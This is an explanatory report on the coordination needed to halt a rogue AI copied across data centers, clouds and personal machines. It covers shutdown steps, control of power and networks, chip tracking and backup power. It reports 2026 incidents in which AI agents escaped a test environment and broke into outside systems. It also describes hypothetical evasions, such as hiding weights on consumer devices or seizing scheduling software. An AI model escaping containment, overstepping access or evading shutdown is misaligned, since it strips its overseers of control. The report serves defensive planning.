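# Coordination requirements for shutting down a distributed rogue AI

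## What would it take to halt an AI that runs in many places?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and operators, against their intentions. Most research on the problem is about preventing it, either by training systems to do what their developers want or by keeping them on the machines where they belong. Far less research covers what people should do after an escape. When *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) surveyed the field, most of the directly relevant work was less than a year old, and much of it came from RAND, an American policy research organization.

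*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined an extreme case, in which an AI has spread across the world and threatens the survival of governments, and concluded that existing technical tools were unlikely to stop it reliably. The study deliberately left out simpler measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, though any real response would probably begin with them. No one has yet had to shut down an AI running on many organizations' machines, so claims about how a shutdown would go are based on how the systems involved work and on a few smaller incidents in 2026.

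### Weights, copies and sites

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is a large file of numbers called weights. Once training has produced the file, anyone who has it and suitable hardware can run the model. Each running instance is called a copy, and the machine or group of machines it runs on is its host. Each copy has its own host and its own stream of work, so if a thousand copies are running from identical weights, stopping one does not stop the others.

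Most hosts for large models are in data centers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as large collections of networked, high-power servers for remote computation. A site is a single physical facility with its own power supply and staff. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google rent out computing at their sites over the internet and group the sites into regions, each in one part of the world.

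A commercial model routinely runs at many sites. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes how the company served its Claude models through its own interface and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, on three families of chip. Customers with no legal reason to keep their data in one country can let each request go wherever there is capacity. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers a "global" setting that spreads requests over all its commercial regions. Google Cloud gives the example of traffic that moves from a region in the central United States to one in western Europe when the first runs short of capacity. For customers who need their data to stay in a particular region, Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists regional processing in Europe, the United States, Canada and five Asia-Pacific countries.

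Engineers build systems this way so that the service survives the loss of a site, and the routing would presumably work just as well if someone had switched the site off on purpose. A technician who cuts the power to one region's servers stops the copies there, and the next request goes somewhere else. (This is an inference from how the companies describe ordinary operation. The same companies run the routing, and can presumably close it.)

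Stopping a model may also fail to stop the agent built on it. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions and memory and connects it to tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today in September 2026 that a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code, can run anywhere on the internet, and can switch to another company's model if the first becomes unavailable. Nguyen concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a halt, which seems too strong. A harness does nothing without a model to call, and if the danger came from one model's unusual abilities, an agent that switched to a weaker model would be less dangerous. But the argument does hold for an agent that could do its work with any of several public models.

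### Three cases

Where the copies run matters at least as much as how many there are. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge that shutting down an AI confined to data centers is technically fairly straightforward. They are unsure whether it is feasible at all to shut down one that has spread widely over personal computers. Many situations fall between these two, so it helps to divide the range into three cases.

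**Case A** is a developer's own model misbehaving on infrastructure that the developer owns or rents. The developer has records of where the copies run and contracts with the building owners. This case includes Gruetzemacher's mildest class of incident, in which the response disrupts at most one data center and the developer needs no outside help. A commercially released model would be a larger instance of the same case, with more sites and more building owners.

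In **Case B**, the AI has paid for or broken into accounts and servers at several cloud companies and runs copies of itself there. Nobody starts with a list of the hosts. Each company can examine only its own customers, and a copy that pays its bills may look like any other customer. A host might also be willing to keep the AI running. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, raises the possibility that an escaped AI finds refuge in a rogue state's data center, among people who would not turn it off.

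**Case C** is a smaller model with copies on privately owned machines in many countries. These machines include home computers, office servers, and perhaps a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller). The model has to be smaller because ordinary machines cannot run the largest ones. Gruetzemacher describes such a population as a swarm of unsophisticated copies that is hard to eradicate as a whole. Most of the owners would not know that their machines were hosting copies.

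An incident could pass from one case to the next. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on a few identifiable machines. How quickly the window closes depends partly on how well the AI can copy itself to new hosts, which experiments on self-replication test. In the best-documented incident of 2026, the model itself stayed in case A. Agents running at OpenAI broke into other companies' systems, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the weights left its own machines.

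### Halting, containment and eradication

Halting a copy means stopping it from running. Containment means stopping the AI from spreading or acting, though copies or stored weights may survive. Eradication means removing every running copy and every stored set of weights from which the AI could restart. People loosely call all three "shutting down" an AI, but the OpenAI incident shows how much they can differ.

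In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Agents built on them escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, and OpenAI stopped the active test runs shortly afterwards. In the first hours of July 20, responders ended six processes that the models had created and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had set up for themselves. The same day they blocked the test from running again and cut the research environment's outbound network access. Within about a day OpenAI had halted the copies taking that test, but other work on the research model's family was still running.

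The rest took longer. By July 23 staff had reported every workload on that family shut down, although the report gives July 25 as the day OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the research model. On July 29 they found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model from a stage of its training) from the same family. There is no sign that this checkpoint did any harm, but OpenAI missed it for six days even though it owned the machines, had help from outside specialists and reported no resistance.

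OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public post on the incident that it had deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. It did not try to eradicate the model. These steps are reasonable for a model that a company owns and may need to study, but they leave weights from which the model could run again.

An AI that resists shutdown remains dangerous if it is contained but not eradicated. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment while the AI survives would bring back the original threat. In his hypothetical, the AI splits its weights among many consumer devices before the shutdown and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the authorities appear to be relaxing their restrictions, the program reassembles the model and starts it. Gruetzemacher concedes that a model run this way might be painfully slow, and no one has observed an AI doing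 this. In such a scenario, eradication would require evidence about machines that nobody suspects. Gruetzemacher considers it surefire to leave containment in place indefinitely or to replace the network and computing hardware outright, but he doubts that anyone would choose either option short of a near-existential disaster.

### Seven steps

A shutdown takes the same seven steps whether it involves one server or thousands. Computer security teams already use a coarser cycle of detection, containment, eradication and recovery. The steps below are finer in order to separate what an organization can do alone from what it can do only by talking to others.

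| Step | What it involves | Does it need communication between organizations? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Recognizing that an AI is acting against its operators' intentions | No, if the signs appear on one's own systems |
| Locate | Finding the hosts | Little in case A; a great deal in B and C |
| Decide | Accepting the cost of a shutdown | Only if the operator lacks the authority or wants others to act too |
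| Send the order | Reaching whoever can act on the host | Yes, unless the decision-maker controls the host |
| Carry it out | Stopping the process, or cutting power or network | No |
| Verify | Confirming that nothing still runs | No for one host; yes for the AI as a whole |
| Keep it off | Preventing a restart, or a return from elsewhere | Not to guard one host; yes to remove the copies that could return |

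A step marked "no" in the table may still need a network. An engineer stops a process at a distant site over the same kind of connection that an outsider would use to make a phone call.

Organizations can detect AI incidents on their own, though not always promptly. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company had detected and responded to an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. It did so before anyone had connected the intrusion with OpenAI. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company had reviewed records of its own past tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

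Locating the AI is harder to do alone. Hugging Face could expel the agents from its servers, but it could not stop the models behind them, which were running in someone else's data center. OpenAI had an alert on July 19 but at first no reason to link it to Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the two companies' public disclosures, five days apart, as accounts of one intrusion from opposite ends. This was a single case involving two cooperative companies that could easily reach each other, and they still had to talk to establish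 whose AI it was. Cases B and C might require hundreds of such conversations. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing an AI through its network addresses, among other methods, but acknowledge that the search could prove effectively impossible.

One company can make the decision alone, but it may not want to. Vermeer told USA Today that switching off a data center stops the work of everyone using it, which exposes the operator to angry customers and legal claims. An operator that faces no liability for leaving the machines on might rationally do so. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by members of the US Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down, and involves no physical switch. Such a law might overcome the operator's reluctance, but it would also add an order that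 has to reach the company.

### The dispute over communications

Communication denial means blocking, jamming or destroying the channels people would use to coordinate. Forging messages on those channels is deception, which is a separate problem because the forged messages still arrive. People disagree about how much an AI would gain from communication denial.

On one view, an AI can block the response just by silencing human communications. Nobody can then compile a list of hosts, orders do not arrive, and surviving copies spread back into the systems that defenders have cleared. RAND's crisis exercises lend this some support. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four sessions in which players acted as senior US national security officials while uncontrolled AI agents spread through the world's computer networks. The players wanted a plan for identifying, tracking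 and shutting down compromised systems, and thought that the United States had none. Many also thought that existing systems could be fatally compromised and that the country would need secure communications in reserve. The exercises are evidence of what informed people think they would need, but not of what would happen, because the designers decided in advance how far the agents spread.

The opposing view is that a person can cut the power at a breaker without using a network. Vermeer, who is pessimistic about global measures, told USA Today that a cut-off at the level of a building or data center "could be trivially easy".

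These two positions mostly concern different steps. The breaker argument is sound for carrying out a shutdown, but leaves open how the person at the breaker would know that a rogue AI is running there. The argument from silence is sound for locating the AI and ordering a shutdown, but it assumes that people at a site will do nothing until somebody calls, when they might already have instructions. Gruetzemacher suggests that in the gravest emergencies, operators who can't be reached may need protocols that default to a shutdown.

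The effect of communication denial also differs across the three cases. In case A, the people who notice the problem may be able to walk to the machines, or telephone someone who can, and they have few outsiders to consult. In case C, working telephones might not help much, because no one knows whom to call. If that is right, communication denial would make the most difference in case B, where a handful of cloud companies could probably find and stop the copies if they could share information.

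Vermeer judged that a worldwide internet shutdown by governments could impede a rogue AI's spread and coordination, while severely disrupting human society. An AI that brought the internet down itself would also lose some of its ability to spread and coordinate. It might be disrupted less than its opponents, since it could choose the moment and try to spare the links between its copies, but to do that it would have to find links that its copies use and the people hunting them do not.

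## Who controls the machines, power and networks it runs on?

A copy of an AI needs chips, electricity and, for most purposes, a network connection, which different organizations often supply. In New Carlisle, Indiana, Amazon owns a data center that serves Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the computing equipment there draws 1,037 megawatts, more than at any other AI data center it knows of. Amazon could switch those machines off, and Anthropic could stop its models on them. The electricity supplier could cut the power and the telecommunications companies could disconnect the site, though most of these four parties would know little about the work they were interrupting.

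### What each actor can switch off

| Actor | What it can stop alone | Likely speed | What it can see | What lies beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own runs and its model's public service | Hours | Prompts, outputs and logs of the copies it runs | Copies on machines it neither owns nor rents |
| Cloud company | A customer's account, a machine or a whole region | Minutes, once it knows which | Payment records, chip use, traffic volume | Other companies' customers |
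| Data center landlord | Power to a tenant's hall | Minutes to hours | Power draw, heat, who enters | The tenant's machines in other buildings |
| Electricity utility or grid operator | Grid supply to a site or district | Minutes to hours, plus however long backup power lasts | Electricity use | Sites that generate their own power |
| Network operator | The links it provides to a site | Minutes | Addresses, timing and volume of traffic | The computation itself, and other operators' links |
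| Owner of the chips | The machines it owns, if it also runs them | Minutes, or as long as the company running them takes | Anything from full logs to an invoice | Everyone else's chips |
| Chip maker | Future deliveries and software updates | Weeks or more | Sales records, and data from customers who use its monitoring tools | Chips already in customers' hands |

Events in 2026 support the speed in the developer's row. The other speeds are estimates based on how these businesses ordinarily work, since nobody has timed any of them acting against an AI.

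The developer usually knows the most about what a copy is doing and can take narrowly targeted action. A source close to Anthropic told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that the company had revoked access to its restricted Mythos model in a case involving a global telecom company, without any threat of government action. But developers mostly lack their own hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips.

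A cloud company routinely suspends accounts and ends processes, for example when a customer stops paying. It knows who pays, how busy the chips are and how much data moves. It does not normally inspect what its customers are computing, and many of them would leave if it did.

The company that rents out a machine may not own it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft obtains some of its computing from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers. Outside investors and data center developers also co-own some AI hardware with the technology company whose name is on it. Such an investor could have a legal claim to the chips but no way to log in to them.

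Data center landlords have physical control over their tenants' machines but little information about what those machines are running. In many data centers, tenants own the machines, while the landlord controls the power, cooling and physical access. The landlord's staff can cut power to a tenant's hall without a password, but doing so stops everything in the hall.

A utility can disconnect a big site at the substation that feeds it, and a grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region, can order power cut to a whole district. But data centers keep batteries and diesel generators for outages, so cutting the grid supply stops the machines only when the fuel runs out or somebody on site shuts the generators down.

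A network operator can at best contain copies of the AI, not halt them. When it closes a site's links, the copies inside keep running but can no longer send instructions or spread through those links. Large sites normally buy connections from several operators, all of which would have to close their links.

Because these powers overlap, one uncooperative actor need not block the shutdown once somebody has identified a host. If the cloud company refuses to stop a machine, the landlord may still agree to do so.

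### Can a chip maker switch off chips it has sold?

Generally not. A server in a customer's building does not need the manufacturer's permission to run. If it did, a very small number of companies could halt most of the world's AI. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of AI computing capacity, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That control extends to the chips they have yet to deliver. (A universal off switch would also be a tempting target. A rogue AI with strong hacking skills might use it against everyone else's machines.)

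In 2026, manufacturers became able to learn more about where their chips are. Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, which customers use to monitor their chips across data centers. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to run the tool so that US officials could audit which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data center chips. This is a small fraction of the world's AI chips, which are equivalent to about 17 million of Nvidia's H100, the model that analysts use as a unit of computing capacity.

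The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, would require some check on chips' locations. The permitted methods are inspections, company statements, and location signals sent by the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense package. Congress has not yet passed that package.

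The act would show where chips are but would give nobody a way to disable those that turn up in the wrong place, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out. It also leaves out most of the world's AI chips, including those that stay in American data centers. The committee text of March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, applies only to chips exported to foreign countries or moved within them, and gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement.

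Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who cosponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review of plans for a stricter bill next year that would require a license to operate advanced chips. Each chip would have to verify its license before going online. A regulator could then presumably stop a chip by withdrawing its license. This would come close to a remote off switch, but only for chips built to make the check.

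In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues put on-chip location tracking and on-chip usage controls in their lowest category of readiness, for technology without a working prototype. Their assessment of location tracking already looks dated. Foster says Nvidia's representatives responded to the act's tracking requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. The 2026 measures do little to change the assessment of usage controls.

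### The smallest group that would be enough

Several actors can often stop the same copy, so a shutdown does not need all of them. A sufficient set is the smallest group of actors that can together stop every copy.

Suppose an AI has four copies. Two run in one building on machines rented from a cloud company, a third runs on the same company's machines in another building, and the fourth runs on a university's server. The landlord of the first building can stop two copies, and the cloud company can stop three. The cloud company and the university can stop all four together, but neither can do so alone, so the sufficient set has two members. In general, each copy has a list of actors able to stop it, and a sufficient set is the smallest group that includes at least one actor from every list. Mathematicians call this a minimum hitting set.

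The number of actors needed depends on how the copies are spread and barely on how many there are. Adding a thousand copies to the cloud company's machines would leave the number at two, but adding one to a hospital's server would raise it to three. Sometimes one actor further up the supply chain could replace several others. If one utility supplied power to all these buildings, it could stop every copy by itself by cutting the power until the backup generators ran out of fuel, but this would also black out the hospital.

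| Case | Smallest sufficient set | Do responders know the members in advance? | What would enlarge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the developer's own infrastructure | The developer, perhaps with the cloud companies that run its model | Yes, from contracts | An outside organization that also holds the weights |
| B: accounts and servers at several clouds | Every company that hosts a copy, perhaps three to ten | No, each company has to search its own machines | One small provider, or a host that refuses to act |
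| C: privately owned machines | The owners of all the host machines, perhaps thousands or millions | No | Every newly infected machine owned by someone else |

The numbers for B and C are illustrative, because nobody has observed either case at scale. All three rows concern halting an AI. Eradicating it could require a larger group, because people who aren't needed to halt it may have stored copies of its weights.

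Even in case A, the developer may not be able to shut down the AI alone. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026, distinguishes between Claude models on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages and those that Google manages. Anthropic might need Google's help to stop the ones Google manages.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to shut down a commercial service of this kind in an evening. The episode is a real instance of case A, although the models had not gone rogue and the government was worried about what people might do with them.

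Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, without success, though a source close to Anthropic disputes that the company refused to resolve the issue. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

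Fable 5 was still available when the 90-minute deadline passed. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., nine hours after the call and a little over four and a half hours after the order.

The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. A cloud company in case B could also have to decide whether to cut off all its customers if it knew that some were fronts for a rogue AI but could not tell which.

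Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) to block the technique Amazon had reported. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1 and to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon afterwards. It calls the order the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. The delay on the clouds suggests that the cloud companies had to do some work themselves to restore access, and they may also have had to do some on the night of the withdrawal.

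This is weak evidence about shutting down a rogue AI, because neither model resisted, copied itself or hid, and everyone involved could reach everyone else by phone. Anthropic withdrew access but evidently kept the weights, since it put the same models back into service within three weeks. Its other models stayed available throughout, so nobody had to cut the power to a building.

Much of the delay seems to have come from argument. Amazon raised the alarm on Thursday evening, and on Friday Anthropic's leaders were still telling officials that the technique was simple and that other models could do the same things. Closing public access to a model that doesn't resist probably takes at most four and a half hours, but that figure is little help in estimating how long people would take to agree to do it.

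### How much computing do a few companies control?

In case B, the size of the sufficient set depends on how many companies have enough computing capacity to run an AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google held about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the AI computing capacity acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

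These figures are encouraging up to a point. All five companies are American, and Meta does not rent out computing through a cloud division. If a rogue AI bought space only from the rest, the sufficient set would have four members, all with headquarters in one country. (What a government could order them to do is a separate matter, and so is the position of their data centers abroad.)

But an AI trying to survive would have good reason to look for space elsewhere. The 29 percent of capacity that the five companies do not own is equivalent to 5 to 6 million H100s. If one copy of a large model needs a server with eight H100s, that capacity could hold more than 600,000 copies with nothing else running on it. Most of that hardware is presumably busy, and an AI could not take it over unnoticed, but the AI could regrow from a handful of copies. The sufficient set therefore has to cover every copy,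 however small a share of the world's chips it runs on.

The owners of that remainder are also harder to trace. Epoch AI attributes a significant minority of the world's capacity to "other" customers, outside the large cloud companies, the leading AI developers and China. Chinese companies hold just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of the total capacity then in use at SpaceXAI, one of the five largest AI developers. People who hold smuggled chips already have a reason to hide them from the authorities.

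The leading AI developers could not monitor most of this hardware. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a third of the world total. Much of the rest runs advertising systems, recommendation feeds and other companies' models. A developer's safety team would have no records of a copy of the rogue AI running there.

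The task looks larger when counted in sites instead of companies. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing, so a response team that reached all of them would still have missed more than half. Smaller models could also run in ordinary data centers. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 of these in the United States alone.

These shares will soon be out of date. New AI computing capacity sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so much of the hardware running today did not exist when Epoch AI made its estimates for the end of 2025. The five companies' share had been rising until then. If it keeps rising, the sufficient set for an AI on the big clouds will stay small, but computing capacity outside those clouds can still grow in absolute terms.

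### Finding the hosts

These companies cannot act on a copy until someone locates it. In case B, investigators would probably start with customer records, because an AI that rents machines needs an account and a way to pay. Barnett and colleagues suggest strong identity checks, like those banks carry out on new customers, at cloud companies, online financial services and online job markets, which a rogue AI might use to gather resources. The checks would slow the AI down and leave records for investigators to search later. They would help less with stolen accounts, where the records name a real customer who is unaware of the misuse.

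Network addresses are more direct evidence. When a copy breaks into a company's systems, it connects from an address, and the provider responsible for that address can look up which customer was using it. Human attackers avoid this by relaying their traffic through other people's machines, and an AI with similar skills could do the same. Each relay adds another provider for investigators to contact. If a copy stays quiet and attacks nobody, investigators have no address to start from.

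Power and traffic patterns might help narrow a search. A server running a large model draws a lot of electricity, and its demand may rise and fall differently from that of a server hosting websites. Barnett and colleagues list classifying workloads from external measurements among the controls a data center could apply, and they see no technological obstacle to data center controls in general. Such measurements could show that a customer who claims to be hosting websites is running an AI. But an AI cloud is full of machines running large models, and external measurements could hardly distinguish a rogue model from a customer's chatbot.

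Text written by an AI can also be evidence. Barnett and colleagues mention watermarks and AI text detectors as possible aids. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's text so that software can recognize it later. Both tools could suggest which model wrote a message, but investigators would still have to trace the message to a machine.

A chip registry would list the places where an AI could run. Barnett and colleagues consider shipment tracking and periodic inspections feasible with existing technology, and urge governments to begin international tracking soon because delay would make it harder. Outsiders have built partial substitutes. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds large sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images, then studies permits and other documents to estimate what is inside. Its database now covers 96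 sites. The method works because a building that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to conceal, but it would not find a few racks in an office basement.

Unannounced inspections would catch some of what satellites miss. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act calls only for "periodic" audits, and that people who know when the auditors are coming can move hardware out first. Even with a perfect registry, investigators would know which machines to check but not which ones host the AI.

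Different organizations hold these records. The cloud company has the customer's name, the network operator has the traffic logs, and a government might have the registry. An investigator who can reach only one of them may not be able to complete the match.

### Why personal machines are the hard case

In case C most of this evidence disappears. An AI that has broken into a home computer has no customer account. The electricity company sees only one household's consumption, and a busy graphics card looks much like someone playing video games. The internet provider sees encrypted traffic. The owner could unplug the computer at any time but has no reason to.

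The actors in the table can also act much less precisely against an AI running on consumer computers. No cloud company or landlord controls the machine. The utility and the internet provider can cut off a household or a district, but not one program on one computer. A registry would have to list an enormous number of devices that people buy in shops, sell secondhand and keep in cupboards. Barnett and colleagues put monitoring or restricting consumer computers in their lowest category of readiness. They hope any system of controls could exempt these computers, but think this might not be possible if capable models had already spread or if dangerous AI came to need very little computing.

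The second of those conditions may be getting closer to being met. The main reassurance in case C has been the size of the most capable models. But Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). A model with 32 billion parameters can run, in compressed form, on one high-end gaming card. This does not yet put the most dangerous abilities on home computers, because matching a large model on some benchmarks falls far short of matching it at hacking or evading capture.

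For an AI that had spread this way, Barnett and colleagues propose further research into drastic last resorts, including shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and releasing cyber weapons that spread as widely as the AI. Each would replace millions of owners in the sufficient set with a few governments or grid operators, and each would do enormous damage to people whose machines were not infected.

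A less disruptive option is to work through the companies that make operating systems. Microsoft and Apple already send automatic updates to a large share of the world's personal computers, and an update could delete a known program from all of them. In theory, the cooperation of very few companies could therefore be enough. But this would work only if investigators had already identified the program and it did not keep changing form, and an AI able to take over a computer could probably also turn off its updates.

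## Can one site be shut down without help from anyone else?

One site can usually be shut down without outside help if someone inside the building cuts the power in the right place. Cutting the supply from outside is much less likely to work, because data centers have backup power for when the grid fails. The person inside also needs to know there is a reason to act. When agents running at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took about nine days to learn that the attack came from its own machines.

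### From the grid to the racks

A large data center takes electricity from the transmission grid at high voltage, and transformers at a substation lower the voltage. The current passes through switchgear, a set of heavy circuit breakers and switches that can feed the building from either the grid or the site's own generators. It then goes to the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which contains batteries and the electronics that switch over to them. Cables run from the UPS through smaller panels to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers.

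If the grid supply fails, the batteries take over before the servers lose power. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, describes the sequence in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Power Magazine, 2026). A switch operates in a fraction of a cycle of the alternating current (a full cycle lasts a sixtieth of a second in the United States), the batteries pick up the load, the generators receive a signal to start, and the site keeps computing.

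A site's backup batteries only have to last until its generators are running, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes reliability standards for the continent's power grids. The review describes some sites with large uninterruptible power supply (UPS) units of 2 to 5 megawatts each, and others with many small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks. A third design stores energy in a spinning flywheel, which supplies power while a diesel engine starts.

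A site's UPS batteries usually last a few minutes to a quarter of an hour, and its fuel tanks half a day to two or three days. Both figures vary a lot from site to site, and fuel deliveries can keep a site running for as long as they continue.

| Where someone cuts the power | What happens to the servers | How long they keep running |
|---|---|---|
| At the utility's line or substation | Batteries take over, then generators | As long as the fuel lasts |
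| At the grid connection, with the generators already disabled | Batteries take over and run flat | Minutes |
| Between the UPS and the racks | They lose power | They stop at once, unless the racks have their own batteries |

A data center is therefore awkward to switch off even when nobody is trying to keep it on. Opening the main grid breaker causes the generators to start. Cutting the power between the UPS and the racks avoids this, but a very large site may have many breakers to open. At 1,037 megawatts, Amazon's data center in New Carlisle would need about 210 to 520 UPS units of the larger kind, though Amazon may have built it differently. At two minutes per unit, one electrician would need 7 to 17 hours to disconnect them all, and ten would need less than two hours. Many servers also have two power supplies on separate circuits, so both circuits have to be opened.

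If the same site used the small units, it would need more than a quarter of a million of them. It would then make more sense to disable the generators, disconnect the site from the grid and wait for the batteries to run down. Some computer rooms also have an emergency power-off button, meant for fires, that disconnects the batteries as well. If neither option worked, staff could turn off the cooling, which NERC counts as critical to a data center's operation. Servers full of AI chips would probably overheat and shut down within minutes, perhaps with some damage.

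### What happened in Northern Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a power line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) places the event in Northern Virginia, which has a very dense cluster of data centers. Automatic equipment at both ends of the line repeatedly tried to reconnect it, and each attempt caused another fault. The line had six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

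About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the grid, and NERC determined that all of it came from data centers. Their own protective controls had switched them to backup power, and utility equipment had not disconnected any of them.

Most of the lasting drop, about 1,260 megawatts, came at the third dip in voltage. Some of the data centers had a control that counts such dips and typically moves the site to backup power after three within a minute. The site then stays on backup power until somebody reconnects it manually. The demand lost at the third dip stayed off the grid for hours, longer than UPS batteries last, so generators must have carried most of it.

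NERC measured only the power the grid was supplying, so the servers' continued operation is inferred. The inference is strong because the data center owners told NERC that they had transferred their load to backup systems, and customers would almost certainly have noticed the outages if more than a gigawatt of servers had suddenly stopped.

In a larger event two years later, on July 22, 2026, about 3,800 megawatts of data center demand switched to backup power after a single line in Northern Virginia failed, according to PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. The data centers switched in two waves, the first of which raised the voltage and so triggered the second. Nine minutes later, PJM had brought supply and demand back within its limits. The grid absorbed the sudden loss of more than three times New Carlisle's demand, which is mildly encouraging for a local operator.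 Someone could probably shut down one site in a hurry without first asking the grid operator's permission, at least on a grid as large as PJM's.

These data centers left the grid by accident, but their equipment would presumably respond the same way if a utility cut them off on purpose. The main uncertainty is that newer AI data centers may have less backup power. A company training a model can resume from a saved checkpoint after an outage, so it may decide that generators for the whole site aren't worth the money. If a site had generators for only half its servers, cutting grid power would stop the other half. Whoever controlled the scheduling software would choose which half kept running, so a rogue AI that controlled it could keep its own copies running.

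### Sites with their own power plants

Some data centers do not depend on the grid even in normal operation. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) describes a site in Armstrong County, Texas, where a planned 260-megawatt AI data center would share a grid connection with an existing wind farm. The wider site also has 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines under construction. A utility could not cut off the power those turbines supply to servers.

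Outsiders also have less control over a site with no grid connection. In Texas, such sites generally fall outside the grid operator's process for connecting large customers, although they may still have to register with the state's regulator, according to the American Public Power Association (2026).

But while diesel sits in a tank on the site, gas usually arrives through a pipeline, and few sites store much of it. The turbines can run for months without a delivery, but they stop soon after someone closes the valve. Staff could close it on the site, or the pipeline company could cut off the gas from somewhere else. The pipeline company would then replace the utility as one of the actors able to stop the copies there. It would also have to cut off any backup supply, and it would know even less than a utility about what the machines were doing.

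### The Texas shutoff law

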